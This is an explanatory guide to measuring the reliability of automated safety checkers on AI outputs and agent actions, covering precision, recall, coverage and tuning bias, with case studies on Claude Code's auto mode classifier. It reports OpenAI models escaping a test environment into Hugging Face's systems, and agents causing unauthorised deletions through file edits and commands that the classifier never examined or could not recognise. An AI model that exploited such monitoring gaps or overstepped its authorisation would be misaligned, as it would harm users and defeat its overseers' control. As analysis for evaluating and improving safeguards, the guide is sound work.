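# How to measure the reliability of automated safety checks on AI outputs and actions

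## What a safety checker does and what its error rates mean

An automated safety checker is a program that sits between an AI system and the people or machines its work reaches. It judges whether a piece of text the system has produced, or an action it is about to take, breaks a stated rule. A violation is an output or action that breaks the rule, whether or not the checker flags it. A flag is the checker's verdict that a case is a violation. Developers use checkers because people cannot review everything, and review poorly when they try. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a user's machine, and in its manual-approval mode it asks the user's permission first. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stop looking closely at what they approve.

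### Kinds of checker and what a flag sets off

The simplest checkers apply fixed rules. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, includes one that only looks up each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier of a published paper. A flag from a citation checker amounts to an accusation against a named author, so a person has to confirm it before anyone acts on it. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran a citation checker in 2026, rejected papers with confirmed invented citations, and reported a significant share of false alarms. Fixed rules can also approve cases. Claude Code keeps a list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and runs them without further checks.

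A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples. It usually gives each case a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. In the common arrangement, which is the setting for *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), the application submits every prompt and response to the classifier and blocks the pair if the verdict is "unsafe". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more layered design, which guards Anthropic's models against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends those it flags to a second classifier that uses more. If the second classifier also flags the exchange, it ends in a refusal. Because a flag from the first classifier doesn't affect the user, one version could send about 10% of traffic to the second. In a trial on production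 traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal.

Other checkers are general-purpose language models that apply written criteria, which is called using a language model as a judge. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a judge in place of most approval requests. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and quickly decides whether to allow the action before it runs. If it decides to block, the same model reviews the case with step-by-step reasoning. If it flags the action again, the system blocks it and tells the agent to find a safer route. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the system brings in the human. On real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick pass alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full procedure wrongly flagged 0.4%. Most of those remaining errors led to one retry. A product can also combine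 different kinds of checker, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that fixed permission rules still run before the judge.

Monitors read the record of an agent's whole session, but they differ in what that record includes. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) lists monitors that work from actions, tool calls, the model's written reasoning and its internal activations. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied monitors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Their monitors score each session after it has ended, and an alert sends the session to an analyst. Because detection comes after the session, a monitor that finds 90% of hijacked sessions prevents none of them, and money may already have left the account by the time the analyst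 is alerted.

### Four outcomes, five rates

Whatever the kind of checker, each case ends in one of four ways.

| | The case is a violation | The case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker flags it** | Caught violation (true positive, TP) | False flag (false positive, FP) |
| **Checker passes it** | Missed violation (false negative, FN) | Correct pass (true negative, TN) |

To fill in this table, an evaluator needs a reference label for every case, which is a judgment, treated as correct, about whether the case is a violation. *Regime-Conditional Verification* notes that, without an agreed definition, "safe" in practice often means whatever the deployed classifier lets through. By that definition a checker could never miss a violation, so the label has to come from somewhere other than the checker. Kim and colleagues based most of their labels on how they had built each entry, and used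 language models as stand-in raters in one reliability check.

Five rates follow from the counts.

| Rate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of violations does the checker flag? |
| Miss rate, or false-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall | What share of violations gets past it? |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of harmless cases does it flag? |
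| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of flags is right? |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all cases | How common are violations in the first place? |

Error rates are easy to misread because they can have different denominators. "The checker is wrong 5% of the time" could mean that it misses 5% of violations, that it flags 5% of harmless cases, or that 5% of its flags are false, and these can describe three very different checkers. The 0.05% reported by Cunningham and colleagues is the share of all traffic flagged. When violations are rare, this means the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, but recall can't be inferred from it.

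Someone using a coding agent mostly cares about the false-positive rate, which measures how often harmless work will stall, and the miss rate, which measures how much of the danger remains if they leave the agent alone. A developer has to choose the operating point, the threshold or setting that determines both recall and the false-positive rate. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless cases. The developer also has to staff the review queue, so they need to know the precision, which is the share of reviewers' time spent on real violations.

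The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their content moderation at least once a year, and the European Commission includes "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated systems in what the reports should cover. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* set standard forms, and the first reports in that format were due in early 2026. The Act does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that it should mean precision and recall, since otherwise each platform can report whichever metric suits it. They tie precision to freedom of expression, because low precision means that many of the removed posts were lawful, and treat recall as the measure of how effective moderation is. There is also a case for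 requiring the false-positive rate, since precision is more useful to someone whose post has already been removed than to someone about to post something lawful.

### Why precision does not carry over from a benchmark

Suppose a hypothetical checker with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% screens 100,000 actions by a coding agent, of which 1 in 1,000 is a violation. It catches 80 of the 100 violations and misses 20. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Only 80 of the roughly 580 flags are real violations, so precision is about 14%. On a benchmark where half the cases are violations, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 99%.

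| | Live use, 1 violation in 1,000 | Benchmark, half violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 50,000 |
| Caught | 80 | 40,000 |
| Missed | 20 | 10,000 |
| Harmless cases | 99,900 | 50,000 |
| False flags | about 500 | 250 |
| Precision | about 14% | 99.4% |

The checker itself has not changed. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is no better a guide. In live use this checker is right 99.5% of the time, while a program that never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

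The general formula makes the dependence visible:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The number of true flags per false flag equals recall divided by the false-positive rate, multiplied by the number of violations per harmless case. For the invented checker, recall divided by the false-positive rate is 0.80 / 0.005 = 160. The balanced benchmark has one violation per harmless case, so the checker raises 160 true flags for each false one. In live use there is one violation per 999 harmless cases, and it raises about six false flags for each true one. For half of its flags to be right in live use, with recall still at 80%, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 0.5% to 0.08%.

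A checker's precision depends on the mix of safe and unsafe cases it was tested on, so a benchmark precision figure can't be applied to live use. To estimate precision in live use, an evaluator has to take recall and the false-positive rate from the test, state a base rate of unsafe cases for live use, and recalculate precision from those three numbers.

Kim and colleagues did this for citation checkers. About 54% of the entries in their development set are faulty citations, and on that set GPT-5.1, working as a judge without access to a database, flags 84% of the faulty entries and 41% of the genuine ones. Those rates imply a precision of about 71% on the benchmark. At a base rate of 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, precision falls to 4%, so roughly 24 of every 25 flags would be false. Their chart of recall against false-positive rate shades the region where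 more than 19 of 20 flags are false at that base rate. By the ratio above, a checker falls in that region when its recall is less than about 2.6 times its false-positive rate, as several large models do. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches 91% of faulty citations, but its precision is only 2.6% because it also flags 70% of genuine ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of the independently built tools, about 16%, but misses more than half of the faulty entries. The plain DOI lookup has the lowest false-positive rate in the group, 4.3%, but its precision is only 9.4% because it catches just 22% of faulty entries.

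The 2% base rate is a loose estimate and may be too high, which would make the checkers look more precise than they are. The company GPTZero audited 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference and found invented citations in 53 of them, about 1.1%. A paper has dozens of references, so the rate per reference would be far lower. At a base rate of 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.7's precision falls from 10.7% to 2.9%. The ranking of the checkers barely changes with the base rate, because it depends on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. A benchmark can therefore show which checker is better but still be a poor guide to whether any of them is worth running.

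Tests of agent monitors have the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases in the mixed test sets. None of the eleven varied that share. They then computed precision for their own detectors at an attack rate of 2%. One that caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. For AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that has a language model compare each action with the user's request, precision ranged from 5% to 32%, depending on the benchmark and the model behind it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues similarly that, in tests of the AI systems themselves, a 1% failure rate means something quite different for a rare category of harm than for a common one.

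Recomputing precision for the live base rate assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in live use as in testing, but they often differ. The detector with 7.6% precision flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions from a deliberately harder set. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision could therefore be anywhere from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of harmless sessions. Recall also varies with the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, a content classifier from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) but only 54% of prompt injections against agents, and it wrongly blocked about one in ten harmless cases in both tests. Correcting for the base rate is necessary, but it accounts for only one of the differences between a benchmark and live traffic.

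### How far to trust a measured rate

Each measured rate comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times on fresh samples and computed a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

Suppose an evaluator plants 100 violations in a test and the checker catches 80. Its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 87%. If it catches 800 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 77% and 82%. Ten times as many cases makes the interval only about three times narrower. Small samples are mainly a problem for measuring recall, because violations are the scarce cases in safety work. Anthropic measured auto mode's false-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls, but had only 52 real examples of an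 agent overstepping its instructions on which to measure misses. With 52 examples and a recall of around 80%, the interval is about twenty percentage points wide.

Estimates of precision at a low base rate are uncertain because they depend on a small number of false flags. AlignmentCheck's best result, a precision of 32%, has an interval from 20% to 59%. The monitor flagged about 15 of the 392 harmless sessions used for that estimate.

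What if the count of failures is zero? The estimate is then 0%, which nobody should believe, and the most familiar formula for the interval gives a width of zero as well. A short argument does better. Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent cases. Each case comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Find the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

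(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound. A checker that catches all of 100 planted violations may still have a miss rate of up to 3%, and catching all of 1,000 lowers the bound to 0.3%.

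Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple text classifier that flagged none of their 825 harmless sessions. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its false-positive rate at 3/825, or 0.36%, and their own bound is 0.4%. At a 2% attack rate, the measured precision is 100%, but their bound guarantees only about 77%. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, the precision could be as low as 17%, given the rule-of-three bound and the classifier's recall of 76%. To show that the invented checker had reached the 0.08% false-positive rate it needed for half of its flags to be right, an evaluator would need about 3,750 harmless cases with no false flags.

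The interval accounts only for random variation in which sessions were sampled. That text classifier's error-free result came from the way a language model had generated the sessions from templates. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. On recorded agent runs from another benchmark, the classifier ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones barely more often than chance.

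The derivation also assumes that the cases are independent. Sessions that share a task tend to succeed or fail together, so Abbasi and colleagues computed their intervals for the recorded runs by resampling 117 groups of sessions with a common task rather than 2,686 separate sessions. An evaluator with 1,000 clean cases built from 20 tasks may need to use a number closer to 20 than to 1,000 in the rule of three, which moves the bound from 0.3% towards 15%.

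## Completeness: violations the checker never sees and violations it lets through

The recall figures in the previous section cover only cases that a checker examined. A running system may send its checker only part of what the AI does, so the system can miss a violation either because the checker never examined it or because the checker examined it and passed it. These failures need different fixes. A better classifier can't catch an action that bypasses it, and sending more actions to a classifier that can't recognise the dangerous ones mostly adds delay.

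### Coverage and end-to-end recall

Coverage is the share of violations that reach the checker at all. End-to-end recall is the share of all violations in the system that the checker flags, with those it never examined counted as misses. A simple identity connects them:

end-to-end recall = coverage × recall on the cases examined

It holds because the number of examined violations cancels:

flagged / all violations = (examined / all violations) × (flagged / examined)

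The hypothetical checker from the previous section flags 80% of the violations it examines. If only half of all violations reach it, its end-to-end recall is 40%. Even a perfect classifier in the same position would have a recall of only 50%, because end-to-end recall can't exceed coverage.

Coverage is the share of violations that reach the checker, not the share of all actions. A system could send its checker one action in ten and still have coverage near 100% if nearly all the violations are in that tenth. Designers who exempt routine actions assume that few violations occur among them. Evaluators can't test that assumption from the checker's own log, which contains only the cases it examined. They need a separate record of everything the system did, with a reference label for each case.

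Coverage can also be zero for a whole kind of use because the checker isn't run there. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these evaluations ran with fewer safeguards than its deployed products. The automated review systems that OpenAI uses in deployment were not running, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the behaviour.

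### How auto mode decides what to examine

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of deliberately partial coverage. In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, each action the agent proposes passes through up to three steps.

1. The program compares the action with the list of harmless tools mentioned earlier and with the user's own permission rules. Anything on the list runs at once, and so does anything the user has chosen always to allow, such as a code formatter.
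2. If the action writes or edits a file inside the project directory, it runs without a classifier call. Anthropic's reasons are that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a classifier, and that version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files, lets people review such edits afterwards.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools, file operations outside the project and the launching of subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the task.

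A user's rules could easily leave nothing for the third step. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run automatically, and many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which in effect permits anything. Auto mode therefore ignores the rules on a list of those known to be this broad. Anthropic describes the list as best-effort and inevitably incomplete, so coverage depends partly on each user's settings file.

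The classifier works in the two passes described earlier, and the quick first pass is instructed to err on the side of blocking. A violation gets through if either pass clears it, so the second pass can remove false flags but cannot catch a violation that the first pass missed.

The program deliberately gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile text in a web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier may also lack facts it needs. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up. A separate probe scans tool outputs for signs of prompt injection, but it only adds a warning to what the agent reads.

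The classifier compares each action with more than twenty default rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. It then considers whether the user authorised the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger correctly but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

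### An independent test: AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of miss. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests from four areas of routine system administration: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each area has 32 versions of its request, which vary in how explicitly the user asks, how many targets the wording could cover, and whether the work affects a low-impact or high-impact environment.

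A typical request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where other jobs have similar names. A fixed policy determines which jobs the agent may touch, based on the ticket number, owner and environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests under auto mode in isolated containers, with simulated command-line tools and files that recorded the state of the jobs, services and stored data.

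The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were dangerous, meaning they went beyond what the policy authorised. The classifier never examined 51 of the dangerous actions. Of the 91 it did examine, it allowed 64 and blocked 27. Coverage was therefore 64% (91/142), and recall on the examined actions was 30% (27/91). Multiplying the two gives an end-to-end recall of 19%, which matches the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues report. Their 95% interval for end-to-end recall is 13% to 26%.

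Their counts for each area allow the same calculation, and the results differ a great deal:

| Area | Dangerous actions | Never examined | Examined and allowed | Blocked | Coverage | Recall on examined | End-to-end recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code branches | 22 | 0 | 17 | 5 | 100% | 23% | 23% |
| Cluster jobs | 32 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 94% | 50% | 47% |
| Service restarts | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
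| Stored files | 84 | 49 | 29 | 6 | 42% | 17% | 7% |
| All | 142 | 51 | 64 | 27 | 64% | 30% | 19% |

Nearly all of the coverage gap comes from one area. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it opened the file that listed them and edited the list. Because this file was inside the project directory, the edit skipped the classifier, and the debug log contains no classifier call for it. The agent was using the tool it had available, not trying to evade the check.

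The cluster jobs show why coverage has to be measured as a share of violations rather than of all changes. The agent made 42 of its 89 changes in those jobs by editing files, so the classifier examined only about half of the changes. Coverage was still 94%, because only two of the file edits were dangerous.

Sending every dangerous action to the classifier would have raised end-to-end recall to only 30%, assuming the classifier's own recall stayed at 30%. A perfect classifier with the existing exemption would have reached 64%. The exemption also lowers the overall false-positive rate, because harmless actions that skip the classifier can't be flagged. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it examined (32%), but those 22 were only 20% of all 111 harmless actions.

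Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts more to the breadth of a command than to whether the user authorised its target. It missed 94% of dangerous actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it used the widest wording. The trend is weak or absent within individual areas, so the mix of tasks may explain much of it. Still, the suggestion fits the design, because checking who owns a job requires information from the environment, and most of that arrives in the tool outputs that the program removes.

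Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled each action as dangerous or not under the fixed policy. A human annotator then rechecked 50 actions and agreed on 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels only lowers the miss rate from 81.0% to 79.6%. That understates the uncertainty, because the human checked only about a fifth of the actions. The same rate of disagreement across all 253 would mean about 30 disputed labels. All six disputes also concerned file edits, where the coverage gap lies. If all 30 were harmless edits that Opus had labelled as dangerous and that had skipped the classifier, coverage would be 81% instead of 64%, but end-to-end recall would still be only 24%. The finding that most dangerous actions got through is therefore much more certain than the exact size of the gap.

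Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported on real cases. They attribute the difference to the workload rather than to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which an agent had overstepped, while AmPermBench deliberately places authorised and unauthorised targets close together. The coverage figure also depends on the set-up. In the simulation, editing a list of jobs counts as cancelling them, but on most real clusters it would cancel nothing. The coverage gap matters more for projects whose files control live systems, such as configuration files and cloud infrastructure definitions.

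### Later versions, and actions whose text hides their effect

The test results apply to auto mode as it was in April 2026, and the product has changed quickly. Soldani (2026) checked one edition of *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against version 2.1.241 on 23 August and the next against version 2.1.322 on 12 November.

According to *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's official documentation for Claude Code, edits in the working directory still skip the classifier unless they affect protected paths such as version-control data, shell start-up files and Claude Code's own settings. A file listing stored data, like the one in AmPermBench, is not protected. The classifier now runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, and it receives the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also receives a report on what would be lost.

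Two of the newer blocking rules closely match the AmPermBench tasks. One blocks changes on a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named. The other blocks deletion of a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Recall on the actions the checker examines has therefore probably risen, but edits are still exempt.

Nobody appears to have repeated AmPermBench on a later version of auto mode. The closest thing to a re-test is *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which ran auto mode in October on tasks that use only shell commands. It used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and replaced the classifier's usual model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so its figures reflect auto mode's design more than the product that Anthropic's customers use.

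In 102 of the tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool whose code also does something destructive. For instance, one database command performs the requested update but also deletes three tables. These are all shell commands, so the classifier checks every one. Even so, 63% of these tasks ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 72% when the agent ran with no approval step.

The command's text doesn't reveal what the command will do. Wu and colleagues paired each dangerous task with a safe twin that has the same request and command but harmless tool code. A checker that receives only the request and the command gets identical input for both, so it can block one and allow the other only by luck. Their own system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works, runs the command there and gives a language model a short report of the effects. If the model blocks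 the command, Caper restores the snapshot. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1% of the twins. Without the report, the same model wrongly blocked 62% of the twins. Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the twin tasks, which may favour their system over its rivals, but the comparison with and without the report changes only the evidence the model receives. A violation can therefore count as "examined" even though the checker had no means of recognising it, and more training on the same input would not help.

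OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer comparable to Claude Code's. It also exempts local work by default, examining only requests that reach outside the workspace. Wu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tasks would never have reached it.

Cases can also go missing from the test itself. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences that limit what agents may do, could test auto mode only on calls the agent issued. The agent didn't always issue the call the testers wanted, so auto mode's score covers fewer cases than the other defences' scores. The testers had put their instruction in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model. When they moved it to the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. The classifier treats a user's explicit request as authorisation, so a tester who plants a violation by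 asking for it as the user may have made it permissible.

### A judge whose findings went nowhere

In auto mode a block at least takes effect. Some systems produce flags that nothing acts on, and then the identity needs another factor:

share of violations stopped = coverage × recall on the cases examined × share of flagged violations that the system acts on

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a system in which this last factor was zero. They studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns. A language model judged whether the agent had understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its service. It could also add a free-text note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether each conversation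 passed. People also read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls, and their findings served as the reference labels.

In one batch the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automated system had caught two, or 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 separate defects, but the gate had not failed any of the conversations. A later batch of 160 produced 147 suspected problems, of which a second round of review confirmed 85 and rejected 22. The batch added 14 recurring problems to the list, including several that had returned after the developers fixed them.

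In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote bug notes on 125, and 114 of those notes described a fault in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. The judge had no category for such faults, so it recorded 113 of the 114 as problems of brand tone. The gate failed none of the 220 conversations because it did not use the judge's notes or scores. It could fail a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a failed hard-coded check. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate had failed 121, all because the agent had not replied.

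This wiring explains why the gate caught nothing in the 100-conversation batch. Zhang and colleagues use the rule of three to put an upper bound of 13% on the gate's recall there, but a larger sample would not have produced any catch that depended on the judge's opinion. For the same reason, a gate that flags nothing can't be used to estimate how common defects are. The 2 of 9 catches that Zhang and colleagues credit to the gate are puzzling, because they also say it ignores quality. Those catches may instead have come from a hard-coded check or from a log that stores the judge's low scores.

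They divide the faults by how much of the conversation a reader needs to recognise them. A made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language is visible in a single turn, and they rate the judge's ability to catch these as medium. A wrong price also appears in one turn, but the reader has to compare it with the cart, and the judge rarely catches it.

Their rating for faults that appear only across turns ranges from low, for errors about what is in the cart, to almost none, for losing track of which offer the customer means. In one conversation, the customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says "just confirm my order". A reader has to know which offer the customer is accepting to judge the agent's response. In another, the customer mentions a dairy allergy when the cart already contains dairy.

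These ratings are verbal grades with no counts behind them, and the judge's notes match them poorly. Most of the notes were about the cart or the confirmation step, cross-turn faults that the judge supposedly tends to miss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge usually detected the faults, but that the scoring categories and the gate discarded what it found.

That may be too generous to the judge. Two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and together they flagged 20% of the sample. The judge wrote bug notes on 57% of the 220 conversations it reviewed. If the two sets are comparable, at most about a third of the notes pointed to a defect that either annotator would have reported. Connecting the notes to the gate would then catch more faults but also fail many sound conversations.

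It is unclear how independent the reviewers were of the people who built the system. The study's three authors work at a company called Lumivate and had access to the agent's code and internal logs. The figure of 0 out of 23 comes from a single analyst. In the largest batch, a verifier "prompted to refute" each finding checked the reviewers' work, so some of the reviewing may also have been automated. The generated conversations also over-represent the long, complicated orders on which the gate does worst. These problems don't affect the account of the wiring, which comes from the code and the logs, but they make the recall percentages much less certain.

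### What counts as one violation

The ordering study's two results differ partly because the 22% is a share of recurring problems and the 0% is a share of individual defects. In the 22% figure, a recurring problem counts as caught if the system recorded it at least once, even if it got through many other times, and a rare problem counts as much as one that ruins one order in ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not combine the batches into a single recall figure.

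The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let r be the recall on a single dangerous action, and suppose that a session contains k such actions and that the checker's verdicts on them are independent. The chance that it flags at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^k

and the chance that it flags all of them is r^k. With r = 30%, roughly the classifier's recall in AmPermBench, and three dangerous actions per session, the checker flags something in 66% of the sessions and flags everything in 2.7%. So the same checker has a recall of 66%, 30% or 2.7%, depending on what the evaluator counts. In practice, verdicts on similar actions tend to agree, which pulls the three figures closer together.

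Recall per session is the useful measure when an analyst reviews whole sessions afterwards, because one flag is enough to bring a session to their attention. If each action can delete something permanently, a single miss can cause the harm, so recall per action matters more. But recall per action can also mislead, because an agent may reword a blocked command and try again. A checker that stops a deletion twice and allows the third attempt has a recall of 67% per action but has failed to protect the data. Ji and colleagues found that retries also inflated the number of false flags in the service-restart tasks, because the agent retried blocked commands one target at a time.

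With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when nothing checked its actions, a difference of four tasks. The classifier blocked 27 dangerous actions, but blocking an action doesn't ensure that the rest of the task goes well, and some blocks stopped legitimate work. In the stored-file tasks, the safe completion rate fell from 21.9% to 18.8%.

Anthropic's August 2026 results for auto mode cover commands, sessions and attempted prompt injections, so the figures aren't interchangeable. In a controlled study, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a recall of 89% per command. Among real auto mode sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, 2.4% contained a severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This isn't a recall, because it doesn't include blocked violations. None of 720 attempted prompt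 injections succeeded, but this result measures the agent and all its defences together.

The unit also affects how much a clean result can prove. The 720 attempts were 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if the ten runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way.

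## Why estimates from development experience are weak evidence

Few teams have the complete, labelled record needed to measure end-to-end recall. They usually have development evidence instead, meaning the impressions, counts and test results they gather while building and tuning their own checker. This includes incidents that colleagues remember, test cases added as the checker developed, and a feeling that it catches most of what matters. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published claims about their checkers based on such evidence.

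The argument against relying on such evidence has five premises:

1. The team knows only the violations that somebody noticed.
2. It tunes the checker on those same violations.
3. It applies its own idea of what a violation is.
4. It has few cases.
5. The checker keeps changing, so old results describe versions that no longer run.

If these premises hold, recall on the development cases is a poor estimate of recall on all violations, and probably too high. Selective noticing, tuning and a definition of violations written by the developers usually raise the estimate. A shortage of cases makes it imprecise but doesn't bias it, and changes to the checker can make it too high or too low.

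### Violations that nobody noticed

A team can miss even a very serious violation. OpenAI's models first tried to leave their test environment on 9 July 2026 and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Hugging Face published an account of the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's employees found the traces in their own logs only the following weekend. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also puts the delay at a week. If OpenAI had listed its known violations on 15 July, the list would have left this one out.

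An incomplete list of violations inflates a recall estimate if people tend to notice the same violations that the checker catches. If people notice violations at random, it doesn't bias the estimate. Suppose that half of all violations are blatant and half are subtle, and that the checker flags 90% of the blatant ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Its true recall is 70%. Suppose also that people notice 60% of the blatant violations but only 10% of the subtle ones. Out of 1,000 violations, they notice 300 blatant and 50 subtle ones, and the checker flags 270 and 25 of these. Recall on the 350 known violations is 295/350, or 84%.

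The general relation is

recall on noticed cases = true recall + covariance(noticed, flagged) / share noticed

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to flag the same violations that people notice. In the example, the covariance is 0.05 and people notice 35% of violations, so the estimate is too high by 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14 percentage points. An audit of live traffic can measure the covariance for a real checker.

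The covariance can also be negative. Once a checker is running, the actions it blocks do no damage, so nobody has a reason to report them. People report the actions it wrongly allows, because those cause damage. An incident log from this period will therefore contain mostly misses, and recall computed from it will be too low. The estimate depends on whether the team collected its cases before or after switching the checker on.

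### Tuning on the test cases

Developers normally score each new version of a checker's prompt on the violations they know about and keep the version that does best. Suppose a team writes 20 versions, each with a true recall of 80%, and scores them all on the same 52 violations. An average version catches about 42. The standard deviation is √(52 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.9 violations, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average almost 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring version therefore catches about 47 of the 52, a measured recall of about 90%, but its expected recall on new violations is still 80%, the same as the other 19.

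The effect grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of cases:

| Versions tried, each with a true recall of 80% | Average best score on 52 cases | Average best score on 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 86% | 81% |
| 20 | 90% | 82% |
| 100 | 93% | 83% |

A confidence interval does little to correct for choosing the best-scoring of 20 versions, because the usual formula ignores the other 19. With 52 cases, the chosen version's 95% interval would lie entirely above its true recall about a quarter of the time.

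This calculation treats the versions' errors as independent. Real versions share most of their wording and often run on the same model, so they tend to miss the same cases and their scores rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the winner's advantage is multiplied by roughly √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the best of the 20 would show about 85%, and if the versions were nearly identical, the advantage would nearly disappear.

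On the other hand, the example accounts only for luck. Developers also read the cases a checker missed and write new instructions for them, which can raise the score on those 52 cases without helping much elsewhere. The true inflation could be smaller or larger than ten points, and nobody can work it out from the final score.

The team can reasonably choose the best-scoring version, which may well be the best one, but it should not report that version's winning score as its recall. To estimate recall, the team needs a held-out set of test cases that the developers never saw and could not tune on.

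Tuning can also distort comparisons between checkers. OpenAI found that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those using GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, but acknowledged that part of Sol's lead came from a monitoring prompt that its staff had optimised for Sol. Medical studies have a similar problem. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review of blood tests for Lyme disease, found that researchers often set the threshold for a positive result only after the study was done.

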